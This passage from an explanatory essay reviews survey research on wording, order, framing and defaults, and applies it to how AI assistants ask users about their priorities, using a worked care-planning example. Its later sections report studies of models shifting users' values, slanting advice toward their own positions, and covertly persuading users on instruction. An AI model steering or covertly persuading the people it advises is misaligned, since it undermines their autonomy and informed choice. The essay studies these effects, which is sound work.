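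These effects are stronger when people have to estimate. Schwarz reports that the range of the scale influenced older people more than younger ones when they estimated how often they did ordinary things, such as buying birthday presents. It influenced them less on questions about physical symptoms, which older people tend to monitor. So Ana could probably say how often she loses her balance whatever scale she saw, but might rely on the scale to say how often she goes out. Schwarz advises asking for the number directly, in stated units. For ratings, Krosnick recommends labeling every point in words.

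### Order, and the difference between reading and listening

An earlier question can change what people compare a later one with. Schuman and Presser asked whether a married woman who wanted no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. Fewer people said yes if they had just answered a question about abortion for a serious defect in the baby, because not wanting more children then seemed a weaker reason. Schwarz reports that the order changed the result by 19.5 percentage points among younger respondents and made no difference among those aged 65 or older.

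Laboratory experiments suggest that older people with poorer working memory were less affected by question order because they no longer had the earlier question in mind. But Schwarz cautions that this may apply only to questions people aren't very involved in. When the subject is personal or emotional, older people might find it harder to put the earlier question aside. Ana is 61 and the subject is her own future, so an assistant shouldn't count on her forgetting that it began by asking about falls.

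The order of the answers, by contrast, affects older people more. In a telephone survey, interviewers asked whether divorce should be easier to obtain, more difficult to obtain, or stay as it was. Putting "more difficult" last instead of second raised the share of people choosing it by 36.4 percentage points among those aged 70 or over, and by a statistically insignificant 5 points among those under 55.

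Whether an option gains from coming first or last depends on whether people read the list or hear it. Listeners tend to consider the last option first, because they can still remember it, and may accept it if they think of a good reason for it. Readers start at the top. In an experiment that asked younger and older adults which of four cities was most attractive, both groups chose Washington, DC more often when they heard it last or read it first. The difference was similar for both groups when they read the list, but when they heard it, the difference was 24 points for older adults and 8 for younger adults.

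People may therefore lean toward Plan B when a voice assistant describes Plan A and then Plan B, but toward Plan A when they read the same text on a screen. Survey researchers can vary the order between people so that the effect averages out. That doesn't help Ana, who is selling one house and hears the plans in only one order. If the assistant also showed her both plans in writing while they talked, she at least wouldn't have to hold them in memory.

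Some of the evidence on context is also weak. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a project that replicated 11 of 12 experiments in a large, nationally representative sample. The exception was one of Schwarz's, in which people who had to recall many examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves as less assertive, supposedly because recalling so many felt difficult. Another Replication Index article argues that Schwarz and Fritz Strack cited evidence selectively for their claim that context strongly affects how satisfied people say they are with their lives. The evidence that an earlier question can change people's answers is stronger for specific issues than for how they view their whole lives.

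### Describing the same options differently

A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by describing the same options differently. The standard example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked groups of participants to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. Each group chose between a certain result and a gamble.

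| | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described as lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Described as deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 people are saved, 400 die, so the options are the same in both rows. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses.

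This result has held up well. The Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 2014 with 36 samples and over 6,000 participants, and found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half the original size. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, also found a moderate average effect from describing a moral choice by its good or bad outcomes.

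Critics dispute whether the disease problem shows that people are irrational. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". If so, the two wordings of the certain option don't mean the same thing, and it's reasonable for people's choices to depend on which one they see. An assistant would still have to worry about the effect, because Ana could fill in what a sentence leaves out in the same way.

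In the made-up example from earlier, Ana's risk of a serious fall is 20% a year at home and 8% in assisted living. The assistant could tell her that her risk would be two and a half times as high at home, or that she would have an 80% chance of getting through the year without a serious fall at home, compared with 92% in assisted living. Both statements are true, but the first is likely to make Plan B look better. A more complete version would be "Out of 100 people like you, 20 would have a serious fall at home and 80 wouldn't. In assisted living, 8 would and 92 wouldn't."

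### When a choice and a price disagree

People can also reverse their preferences when the method of asking changes, even if the description stays the same. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets. One bet offered a likely but small win, such as a 99% chance of $4, and the other offered a larger but less likely win, such as a 33% chance of $16. Each also carried a small possible loss. People often chose the safer bet but set a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 participants, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

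This is called a *preference reversal*. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless experiments caused it, and tried to make it disappear by using real money and better controls. They reported in 1979 that it was still there. A common explanation is that people pay more attention to the dollar amounts when they name a price, and to the chance of winning when they choose.

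Fischer's results on importance ratings and trade-off questions are a milder example of the same problem. Asking Ana what monthly fee each plan would be worth could draw her attention to money, and she might give the higher figure to a plan she wouldn't choose. If her figures and her choice disagree, the assistant shouldn't pick whichever answer fits its draft. It could tell her they disagree and ask what she was thinking about when she gave each answer.

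### Defaults in decisions about care

A *default* is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. The study closest to Ana's situation is *Default Options in Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals for End-of-Life Care* (2013), by Scott Halpern and colleagues. An advance directive is a document in which people state what medical care they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. The researchers randomly gave each of 132 seriously ill patients one of three versions of the directive, and patients could override any default.

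| Version of the form | Patients who chose comfort-oriented care |
|---|---|
| Comfort-oriented care already selected | 77% |
| Nothing selected | 61% |
| Life-extending care already selected | 43% |

Patients' choices differed by 34 percentage points between the two defaults. Halpern and colleagues concluded that patients may not have deep-seated preferences about care at the end of life. In a larger trial published in 2020, Halpern's group again found that defaults changed patients' choices, but found no difference in how many days they spent alive and out of the hospital.

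Alternatively, the patients may have had preferences but taken the default as a doctor's recommendation, which is reasonable to follow if the doctor knows more. But the default in the trial was random, so it contained no medical advice. Similarly, users could take an assistant's first plan as a recommendation when the assistant drafted it first only because its guess about a priority was 60 to 40.

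The trial allows a rough check of the earlier calculation about drafts. Showing Ana a draft of Plan A was better than asking her a question only if she would correct a wrong draft at least 77% of the time. Suppose the patients who saw no default gave their real preferences. Then 61% wanted comfort-oriented care, but only 43% chose it when the form favored life-extending care, so about 70% of those who needed to override the default did so. The other 39% wanted something else, but only 23% chose something else when the form favored comfort-oriented care, so about 59% overrode that default. Both rates are below 77%.

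Both figures are below 77%. With Ana's numbers, a draft would be worth about 80 or 78 points at those rates, compared with 81 for a reliable question. The differences are small, and people have more opportunities to object in a conversation than on a form. But if seriously ill people override a default 60 to 70% of the time, an assistant shouldn't take Ana's silence about a draft as agreement to sell her house.

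If every patient had one fixed preference, the results suggest that for at least 34% of them, one of the two default forms would have recorded the wrong choice. Averaged over both forms, the choices could have been right at most 83% of the time, so the assumption that Ana's answer would be right 80% of the time doesn't look too pessimistic.

### When a question changes behavior

Asking people whether they will do something can make them more likely to do it. Psychologists call this the *question-behavior effect*. In a 1980 study, Steven Sherman asked people to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society if asked. Nearly half predicted they would. When a caller later made the request, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction.

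Meta-analyses give much smaller estimates. Chantelle Wood and colleagues (2016) combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Sarah Wilding and colleagues (2016) estimated 0.14. Angela Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) included only randomized trials about health and found 0.09. If half of a group would have done something anyway, the question raises that share to between 54% and 60% by these estimates.

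One possible explanation is that a question makes an existing attitude easier to remember. Another is that a person who has said "yes" wants to be consistent. Under the first, asking Ana whether she intends to visit the assisted-living home this month would mainly prompt her to go if she already liked the idea. Under the second, she might go because she had politely said she would.

The value-of-information calculation leaves this effect out, but an effect of 0.09 or 0.24 is too small to matter much when an assistant asks one person one question. The estimates also come mostly from actions such as health checks, not from decisions like selling a house. The effect could matter more when an assistant asks a million people the same question, or repeats it every week.

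### Building a preference or reporting one

Many of these results fit the idea that people construct their preferences while answering, which Slovic developed in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). Baruch Fischhoff's *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991) argues that people have clear views on familiar questions, but for unfamiliar ones they may have only basic values and must work out what those imply. Different ways of asking can make them notice different implications.

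John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade took this further in 1999 with what they called a building code for preferences. If people construct a preference during an interview, there is no earlier preference to compare the answer with. The interviewer can therefore judge only the process, for instance by whether the person considered the main options, faced the trade-offs and used the relevant information. Under this view, the assistant can do a better or worse job of helping Ana decide, even though she may have no existing preference for it to discover.

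The rival view is that people have stable preferences but sometimes report them wrongly, for example when they are tired or unsure what the question means. Plott's version, the discovered preference hypothesis, is that people learn what they want through practice and feedback, so inconsistencies should decrease with experience.

Simple random error can't explain the main results. If people made mistakes equally in both directions, the two versions of the disease problem would have produced similar averages, but they differed by 50 percentage points. A stable preference combined with a biased way of responding could still produce such a gap. This appears to happen with "forbid" and "allow", where people with the same attitude give different answers depending on which word the question uses.

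Other evidence comes from Philip Converse's surveys in the 1950s, in which the same people answered the same political questions two years apart. On several issues, their two answers were only weakly related. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call answers of this kind non-attitudes, because the person answers without having an opinion. Someone constructing a preference does weigh real considerations, but might think of different ones on another day. Converse's results are hard to reconcile with stable preferences on those issues, but they don't distinguish well between a newly constructed opinion and no opinion.

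Evidence from some settings supports Plott. John List found in 2003 that inexperienced collectors at sports-card markets were reluctant to exchange an item they had just received for another of similar value, while experienced traders were not. But people don't sell a house and move into assisted living often enough to learn from practice. Even if Ana would eventually discover a stable preference, she has to decide before she has had any practice.

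People therefore seem to construct their preferences as they answer when they face an unfamiliar choice between important goals, and to rely on stable preferences when the choice is familiar. Most of Ana's choices probably fall somewhere in between. She may be certain that she doesn't want to share a bathroom but have no settled view on how much risk of falling she would accept for her garden.

The evidence is mixed on whether strong feelings protect people from framing. The effect in the German experiments on "forbid" and "allow" was attributed to indifferent people. But when Krosnick and Schuman (1988) compared people with strong and weak attitudes, they found that attitude strength made little difference to most of the question effects they examined. In *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, Schuman and Presser (1977) found that the tone of a word could change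 how an opinion appeared to relate to education, so wording may affect some groups more than others.

Ana's answers over time are a better guide to her priorities than how firmly she states them. Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: it stays the same over time, doesn't change when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does, and fits their related views. An assistant could ask Ana about independence in terms of what she would keep in March, and in terms of what she would give up in April. Consistent answers would be some evidence of a settled priority, though she may just remember what she said before.

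### Wording in the data that trains AI

The same problems affect how assistants are trained. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people compare or rate a model's responses, and developers use the results to train the model to produce responses people would rate highly. If the wording of the rating question changes the ratings, it can also change what the model learns.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to produce such changes on purpose. RLHF methods have to assume how people form preferences, and the researchers wanted people's answers to fit that assumption more closely. Participants learned a simple delivery game in which a vehicle lost a point for every move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes.

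In the wording experiment, nine people answered each version of the question:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The version about immediate outcomes made people slightly more likely to choose the route that had earned more points so far, a statistically significant difference. The version about decision-making had no significant effect. In a follow-up with ten people per version, the game included tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. The researchers meant the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where a route was likely to lead. It had no significant effect on that, but it unintentionally made people significantly more likely to choose the route with better decisions.

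This is weak evidence about framing. With so few people, one or two unusual participants could change the result. The statistical test also treated each comparison as a separate observation, although the same few people made all of them. The three questions differ in meaning, so someone may answer "Which do you prefer?" and "Which has better immediate outcomes?" differently because they read them carefully. And because the game fixed the points, the wording couldn't have changed the participants' goals, only how they applied them.

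A larger experiment, with about 40 people per group, had clearer results. The researchers showed one group how many points each route had earned, and another how far each route fell short of the best possible play. They didn't tell people to use the numbers, but choices in both groups shifted significantly towards the route that looked better on the number displayed. If an assistant shows Ana the two plans with only the monthly cost beside each, it may make cost her priority without asking a leading question.

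Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistencies in existing ratings. In one dataset, PRISM, some people had rated the same exchange more than once. One person rated a greeting and the model's friendly reply at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The team examined 44 cases in which ratings of identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points, and judged that 57% were non-attitudes and 32% were constructed preferences. These labels depend on the team's view of which exchanges could reasonably produce a preference. Because the 44 cases were selected for their inconsistency, the percentages don't show how common either problem is overall.

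In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people had rated how harmful requests to an AI model were, from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of requests that they thought differed only in wording.

| Subject of the two requests | Difference between average ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The education of a bank's executives | 0.0 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 1.1 | 22% |
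| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 14.9 | 24% |

The pairs about the app and the reactor had similar shares of inconsistent people. With the app, people's ratings moved in both directions and the changes nearly canceled out, as you'd expect from random error. With the reactor, the average moved by about 15 points, which is more like a framing effect. It could also reflect a real difference, since one request involved ignoring alarms and the other suppressing an automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues classify large differences in all three pairs as constructed preferences, but the averages suggest that some of them are noise.

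They also ran their own survey of 15 people, using two pairs of differently worded requests. The average ratings differed by 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the difference was statistically significant for one pair. About 13% of participants, which would be two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, because such a large average would require those two people to move across most of the scale, or nearly everyone else to move just under 15 points in the same direction. The survey adds little to the evidence from the larger datasets.

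Developers might respond by removing inconsistent raters, but this could introduce its own bias. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and using only the consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. PluriHarms measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with how much they varied overall. Someone who rated every privacy request as harmful could therefore look more reliable than someone who carefully separated mild requests from serious ones.

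Ratings of an assistant's questions could have the same weakness. Suppose raters prefer "You'd want to stay in your own home, wouldn't you?" to a plainer question because it sounds warmer. A model trained on their ratings would learn to ask Ana leading questions, even if no rater wanted it to influence her decision.

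## What conversations with AI assistants do to users' priorities and scrutiny

An assistant's question comes in the middle of a conversation, unlike a survey question, which stands more or less alone. The rest of the conversation can change what users say matters to them and how carefully they check the final plan. Researchers have recently started to measure both effects.

### Priorities during a conversation and afterwards

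In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether talking a decision through with a model changes people's priorities even when the model recommends nothing. In each of three rounds, their 200 American participants read a real dilemma that someone had posted online, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. One dilemma was whether to move to another city for a better-paid job when a partner liked living in the current one.

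The groups differed only in the second round. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each, for five messages or up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed text of about 350 words, which the researchers put together from the same three models' output. The text appeared on the same screen under the same "Thinking partner" label, but participants couldn't reply to it. Nobody used AI in the first or third round.

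The questionnaire describes people with various aims, and participants rated from 1 to 6 how much each person was like them. It sorts values into four groups. Openness to change and self-enhancement, which covers things like success and influence, make up the personal side. Conservation, which includes security and tradition, and self-transcendence, which is concern for others, make up the social side. Rahman and colleagues subtracted each participant's average rating from the group scores, so that people who rated everything highly wouldn't appear to have different priorities. They then calculated one score:

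Personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

The weights are the number of questions about each group, and a score of zero means the social and personal sides count equally. All four groups of participants started slightly on the social side. After the second round, the three that had talked to a model had crossed to the personal side.

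| Model | Rise in personal focus, compared with the reading group | The same rise in standard deviations (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

If a group started evenly split between the two sides and everyone moved this far, roughly 64 to 70% would end up on the personal side. The change came mostly from participants rating success and influence (self-enhancement) higher, while their ratings of concern for others hardly fell.

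By the end of the third round, the differences from the reading group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant. About a third of that narrowing came from the reading group drifting towards the personal side, so the other groups hadn't quite returned to where they began.

The reading group saw the same dilemmas, wrote advice, answered the same questionnaire and read AI-written text, so none of these can account for the difference. But participants who talked to a model spent about 3.7 minutes more on the second round and had to think of things to say. The models could also raise new considerations, while the fixed text only restated those in the original post. People who had spent the extra time talking to a friend, or just thinking, might have shifted as well.

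All three comparisons also depend on the same 50 readers, so they are not independent. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the shared direction reflects Western values in the models. That is possible, but every dilemma pitted personal interests against social ones, and no group talked to a person or to a model with a different outlook.

Participants' ratings of the assistant's quality, likeability and trustworthiness didn't significantly predict how far their priorities shifted. A developer who asked only whether users liked the conversation would probably have missed the shift.

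### A brief shift and a permanent plan

A shift that fades by the next task does little harm if nobody acts on it. But people often consult an assistant just before making a decision, and Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that the values active at that moment best predict the choice. If Ana signed a contract to sell her house at the end of a long chat, she would still have sold it even though her priorities might be back to normal the next morning.

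Suppose the conversation lowers the chance that her answer is right from 80% to 70%. With the earlier scores, the value of that answer drops from 7.6 points to 1.4. Asking her again the next day would restore the lost 6.2 points, slightly more than the 5 points she loses by being asked another question.

We can't predict from the experiment which way Ana's priorities would shift. In this scheme, independence belongs with openness to change and safety with conservation, but the shift came mostly from self-enhancement, which has little to do with either plan. The participants were also advising strangers. Ana might hold her priorities more firmly because the decision is about her own life, or she might talk to the assistant for much longer and be influenced more.

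Some effects last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told a chatbot to change people's moral judgments. Five-minute chats with it still had an effect two weeks later, while chats with a neutral chatbot had none.

### Checking less after being asked

Clarifying questions can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip to New York. Each decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and a preference that the participant could choose. The assistant asked half the participants about two of their three preferences before answering, and answered the other half straight away.

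Each participant received three answers, two of which each broke a stated requirement. In one task, the participant needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves. The faulty answer fit their choice to do so but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen beside the answer, so participants could find the fault by comparing the two.

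| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the fault in a faulty answer | 38% | 30% |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered to me (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The questions led participants to spend less time reading (by 0.54 standard deviations) and less time deciding whether to ask for changes (0.42), and to accept answers unchanged more often (0.38). The questions had no statistically significant effect on how often participants named the fault or how much they trusted the assistant.

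Participants who had answered questions accepted 60% of the faulty answers when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was in the other part. People who had answered no questions accepted 39%, so nearly all the extra acceptance involved faults in parts the assistant had asked about. Participants also named these faults less often, in 23% of cases compared with 37%.

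The questions made participants more willing to accept both correct and faulty answers, but this doesn't mean they got worse at telling the two apart. They accepted correct answers 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones without questions, and 24 points more often with them. Part of the increase in acceptance was reasonable because the answers suited participants better. Requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% to 11%.

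The better fit also makes it hard to tell why participants checked less. The assistant adapted its answers for the people it had asked and picked options at random for everyone else. Participants may have checked less because they felt understood during the exchange, because the answer suited them, or because they had already read about the options. If the fit was responsible, rewording the questions wouldn't help much.

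Ana could easily run into the same problem. Say she has told the assistant that somebody must be in the house at night. It then asks whether she would rather have one regular carer or more hours from several people, and she chooses the regular carer. The plan it produces has one regular carer, who leaves at eight in the evening. Ana may not notice that this leaves the night uncovered, because the plan matches the choice she just made.

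The value-of-information calculation leaves out the possibility that asking Ana a question makes her more likely to accept a faulty plan. After subtracting 5 points for the burden of asking, an 80% reliable answer from her was worth 2.6 points. Suppose one plan in five had a serious fault that would lose her 50 points. If the question raised her chance of accepting such a plan by 13 percentage points, she would lose 0.2 × 0.13 × 50 = 1.3 points on average, half of what the question gained. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant itself should run extra checks on the parts it has asked about.

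Ana would probably read a plan for her own care more slowly than the participants read about smart locks, because their decisions were imaginary and everyone who passed the attention checks got the same small bonus. But showing her a draft instead of asking the question wouldn't easily solve the problem. Even participants who weren't asked questions named only 38% of the faults, below the 77% that would make a draft the better choice for Ana. The faults in the main experiment were also the kind that is easier to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a factual error.

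### Replies that favor one side

Rahman and colleagues told their models not to take sides. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) looked at what models do without that instruction. They gave six models 220 questions with no agreed answer, on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software and how far to trust AI.

They used four framings, each in a fresh conversation:

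- *Forced choice.* The model had to pick one of two sides. The researchers treated its pick as the model's own position.
- *Advocacy.* The user asked for the strongest argument for one side.
- *Hypothetical.* The user said that someone had asked them the question, mentioned leaning towards one side, and asked for help thinking it through.
- *Advice.* The user had to make the decision, and again mentioned a lean and asked for help.

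Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with the signs set so that positive meant support for the side the model had picked. Let *s*₁ be the score when the user leans towards the model's pick and *s*₂ the score when the user leans the other way.

Own influence = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / 2

Ask influence = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / 2

When users asked Grok 4.6 whether governments should cancel student debt, it opened with "No" whichever way they leaned. Two replies that both score +4 give an own influence of 4 and an ask influence of 0. A model that fully agreed with every user would score +4 and −4, giving an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 4.

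In the advocacy framing, the average ask influence was 3.87 and own influence was close to zero, so all six models could argue for either side. The models differed much more when the user wanted help thinking. The figures below are for policy questions in the hypothetical framing.

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
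| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Grok often favored its own pick, three models mostly followed the user, and two usually reached no conclusion. In the advice framing, ask influence fell by about half a point on average, while own influence stayed much the same. Own influence was more than four times as high on moral questions as on policy questions. That is a little worrying for Ana, whose choice is more personal than a policy question, although Pradhan and colleagues didn't test decisions about care.

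In the hypothetical framing, replies one-sidedly criticized the user's side 46% of the time when it conflicted with the model's pick and 16% of the time when it matched. Users would often have had trouble noticing this pattern, because 85% of these critical replies didn't present any view as the model's own. Claude Sonnet 5 presented a view as its own in 42% of its critical replies, and Grok did in 1%.

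In the three models with public weights, the researchers could also predict fairly well from internal activity whether the user's side matched the model's pick, even when the reply followed the user. When they reversed that signal, the advice reversed in two of the three models. This is good evidence that the pick, or something closely related to it, influences the advice.

High own influence isn't always a fault, though. One question was whether to stand in the aisle while the plane is still taxiing, and a model that discourages this whatever the user thinks is giving good advice, but the score can't distinguish that from bias. Pradhan and colleagues also used models to judge the replies, and didn't measure whether anybody changed their mind. Still, if Ana mentions that she is leaning towards staying at home, one product might encourage her and another might argue for moving, and she would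 see only one of those replies.

### Does one-sided advice change minds?

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had 336 Americans discuss defense spending with one of three chatbots. One argued for lower spending, one for higher spending, and one was neutral. Participants rated their preferred spending on an eight-point scale before and after the conversation.

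On average, support fell by 0.44 points after conversations with the chatbot that argued for cuts and by 0.25 points after conversations with the neutral one. It rose by 0.18 points after conversations with the chatbot that argued for more spending, the only one whose effect differed significantly from the neutral chatbot's. Wise and colleagues write that both effects differed significantly, but in their own test the difference between the chatbot that argued for cuts and the neutral one was not significant (*p* = 0.41).

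They also present the experiment as a test of framing alone, but both one-sided chatbots were instructed to "persuasively convince" the user as well as to appeal to fiscal conservatism. The results are therefore about persuasion in general and can't show what changing the frame would do in an assistant that wasn't trying to persuade anyone.

The most striking claim is that a chatbot's framing can backfire when it conflicts with a person's values. Some people did react badly, including a conservative who swore repeatedly at the chatbot that argued for cuts and a liberal who told the other chatbot it was totally wrong. The ratings give the claim less support than these reactions do.

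| Group and chatbot | Moved away from the chatbot's position | Moved the same way after the neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, chatbot arguing for cuts | 12 of 35 (34%) | 9 of 35 (26%) |
| Liberals, chatbot arguing for more spending | 7 of 62 (11%) | 9 of 68 (13%) |

The difference among conservatives is three people. Wise and colleagues count 32 cases of backfire among liberals, but those 32 people didn't change their ratings. More liberals moved towards the chatbot's position (37%) than away from it. Another 178 people dropped out or didn't qualify for the analysis, some because they ended the conversation early, so the most annoyed participants may be missing. In any case, an assistant's developer shouldn't count on Ana to resist a slanted argument.

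In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own assistant and had 3,160 registered voters use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants used an unmodified assistant for all eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

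Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the shift was 1 percentage point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. But the effect was small even for those who saw one, at an estimated 0.07 standard deviations. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is probably weak persuasion. The typical covert conversation had 54 words in sentences about basic income, compared with 212 in the typical open one. Participants also rated the covert assistant as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it.

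The comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers measured opinion right after the open conversation, while many of the covert remarks were days or weeks old by the final survey. Some of the 21 points might also have faded over a similar period.

Velez and colleagues' main result is reassuring about assistants that slip politics into recipes and travel plans, but less reassuring about Ana's case, because she brings up the subject herself and wants to discuss it at length. A smaller test in the same project is closer to her situation. Participants were asked to discuss social media with an assistant that the researchers had instructed either to give a balanced view or to present social media more positively. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a subtle slant can have a moderate effect that lasts for weeks when the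 user has come to talk about the subject.

The thinking-partner conversations had effects of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, at least as large as that of the open attempt to persuade. The scales measure different things, so the effects aren't directly comparable. Still, it would be surprising if conversations that weren't meant to influence anyone were generally as powerful as deliberate persuasion. With only 50 people in each group, Rahman and colleagues' estimates could easily be too high.

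### The missing experiment on wording

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the assistant's question. A brief search found no study that gave real users the same conversation with an assistant and varied only the wording or answer options of its question about their priorities, though one may exist.

Two experiments come fairly close to testing how an assistant's questions affect the priorities users state. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed only the question, but people were comparing routes in a delivery game. The researchers also proposed several wordings and voted for those they thought would influence people most, so the results don't show how much ordinary differences in an assistant's phrasing matter. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people rated how important various qualities of AI responses were to them, with the items in random order. Order shifted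 the ratings by at most 1.4 points, with no significant effect overall. This is mild evidence that order matters little when people rate a list of qualities in a chatbot's answers, but the participants weren't choosing between two important goals in their own lives.

The conversation experiments don't isolate the effect of a question's wording. Rahman and colleagues' figure of about 0.4 standard deviations includes the effects of a whole conversation and several extra minutes of thought, so it can't be used as an estimate of what a badly worded question does. Zheng and colleagues' questions each offered two options, with a benefit and a drawback for both, and people still checked the answers less. Balanced wording evidently doesn't prevent that, but the experiment had no leading questions for comparison, so it can't show whether slanted wording would have changed people's choices.

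The best evidence on how a question like "You'd want to stay in your own home, wouldn't you?" affects the answer is still the survey research on wording, order and defaults. The effect could be smaller in a conversation, because Ana can object or ask what the assistant means, or larger, because the assistant's next questions, and eventually the plan, would build on her first answer.

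## When a question informs and when it steers

Suppose Ana's assistant describes what a bad fall can do to someone with her diagnosis, then asks whether independence or safety matters more to her. The description is so vivid that half of the people who put independence first answer "safety", as does everyone who puts safety first. The plans have the same scores as before, and the assistant still starts out 60% sure that Ana puts independence first.

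Of 100 users like Ana, 40 put safety first and say so. The other 60 put independence first, but only 30 of them say it. An assistant that believes these answers gives Plan A to the 30 who said "independence" and Plan B to everyone else. Its average score is 0.3 × 90 + 0.4 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 65 points, 1 less than if it had given everyone Plan A without asking.

An assistant that knew about the bias would do slightly better, but only by ignoring the answers. Of the 70 users who say "safety", 30 actually put independence first, so Plan A averages about 55.7 points across the group and Plan B about 54.3. The assistant would therefore choose Plan A after either answer and score 66, as before, so the question would have frightened Ana without improving the choice of plan.

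These answers are right 70% of the time. In the earlier calculation, an equally reliable answer was worth 1.4 points because both groups of users made mistakes at the same rate. Here every mistake moves an independence-first user out of her home, which loses 70 points, while the opposite mistake would lose 50. A developer who checked only how often the answers were right would miss this difference.

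Suppose instead that the question is slanted the other way and dwells on losing the house, so that half of the safety-first users say "independence". Then only 20 users in 100 say "safety", and all of them mean it. If the assistant takes the answers at face value, the result is 0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 76 points, 10 more than not asking. By this calculation, the assistant should ask the slanted question if it has no better one, even though 20 users would end up in the wrong plan and appear to have chosen it. A high value of information therefore doesn't show that a question is fair.

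In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow cite a 1989 result by the economist John Geanakoplos that free information can hurt people who take signals at face value. Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, gives the example of a wall that is probably red but may be white under a red lamp. It looks red either way, so people who believe their eyes become surer that it is red, whatever its color. Das argues that, on some views of what counts as evidence, even a perfectly rational person can be in this position. An assistant that talks about falls until Ana says "safety" creates the same problem, because she would end up saying it whatever her priorities were.

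### When the question changes the priority itself

So far, the question about falls has changed only what people say, but it might also change what they want. The assistant couldn't tell from the answers whether it had, because 70 users in 100 would say "safety" in both cases.

A change in Ana's priorities changes how good each plan is for her, so the guarantee that a free answer can't hurt no longer applies. Ahmed and Salow call this guarantee Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good.

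Suppose the 30 independence-first users who say "safety" have really changed their minds. The average score then depends on whether the assistant judges the plans by their old priority, independence, or their new one, safety.

| | By the priorities users started with | By the priorities they ended with |
|---|---|---|
| Don't ask, and give everyone Plan A | 66 | 66 |
| Ask, and follow the answers | 65 | 83 |
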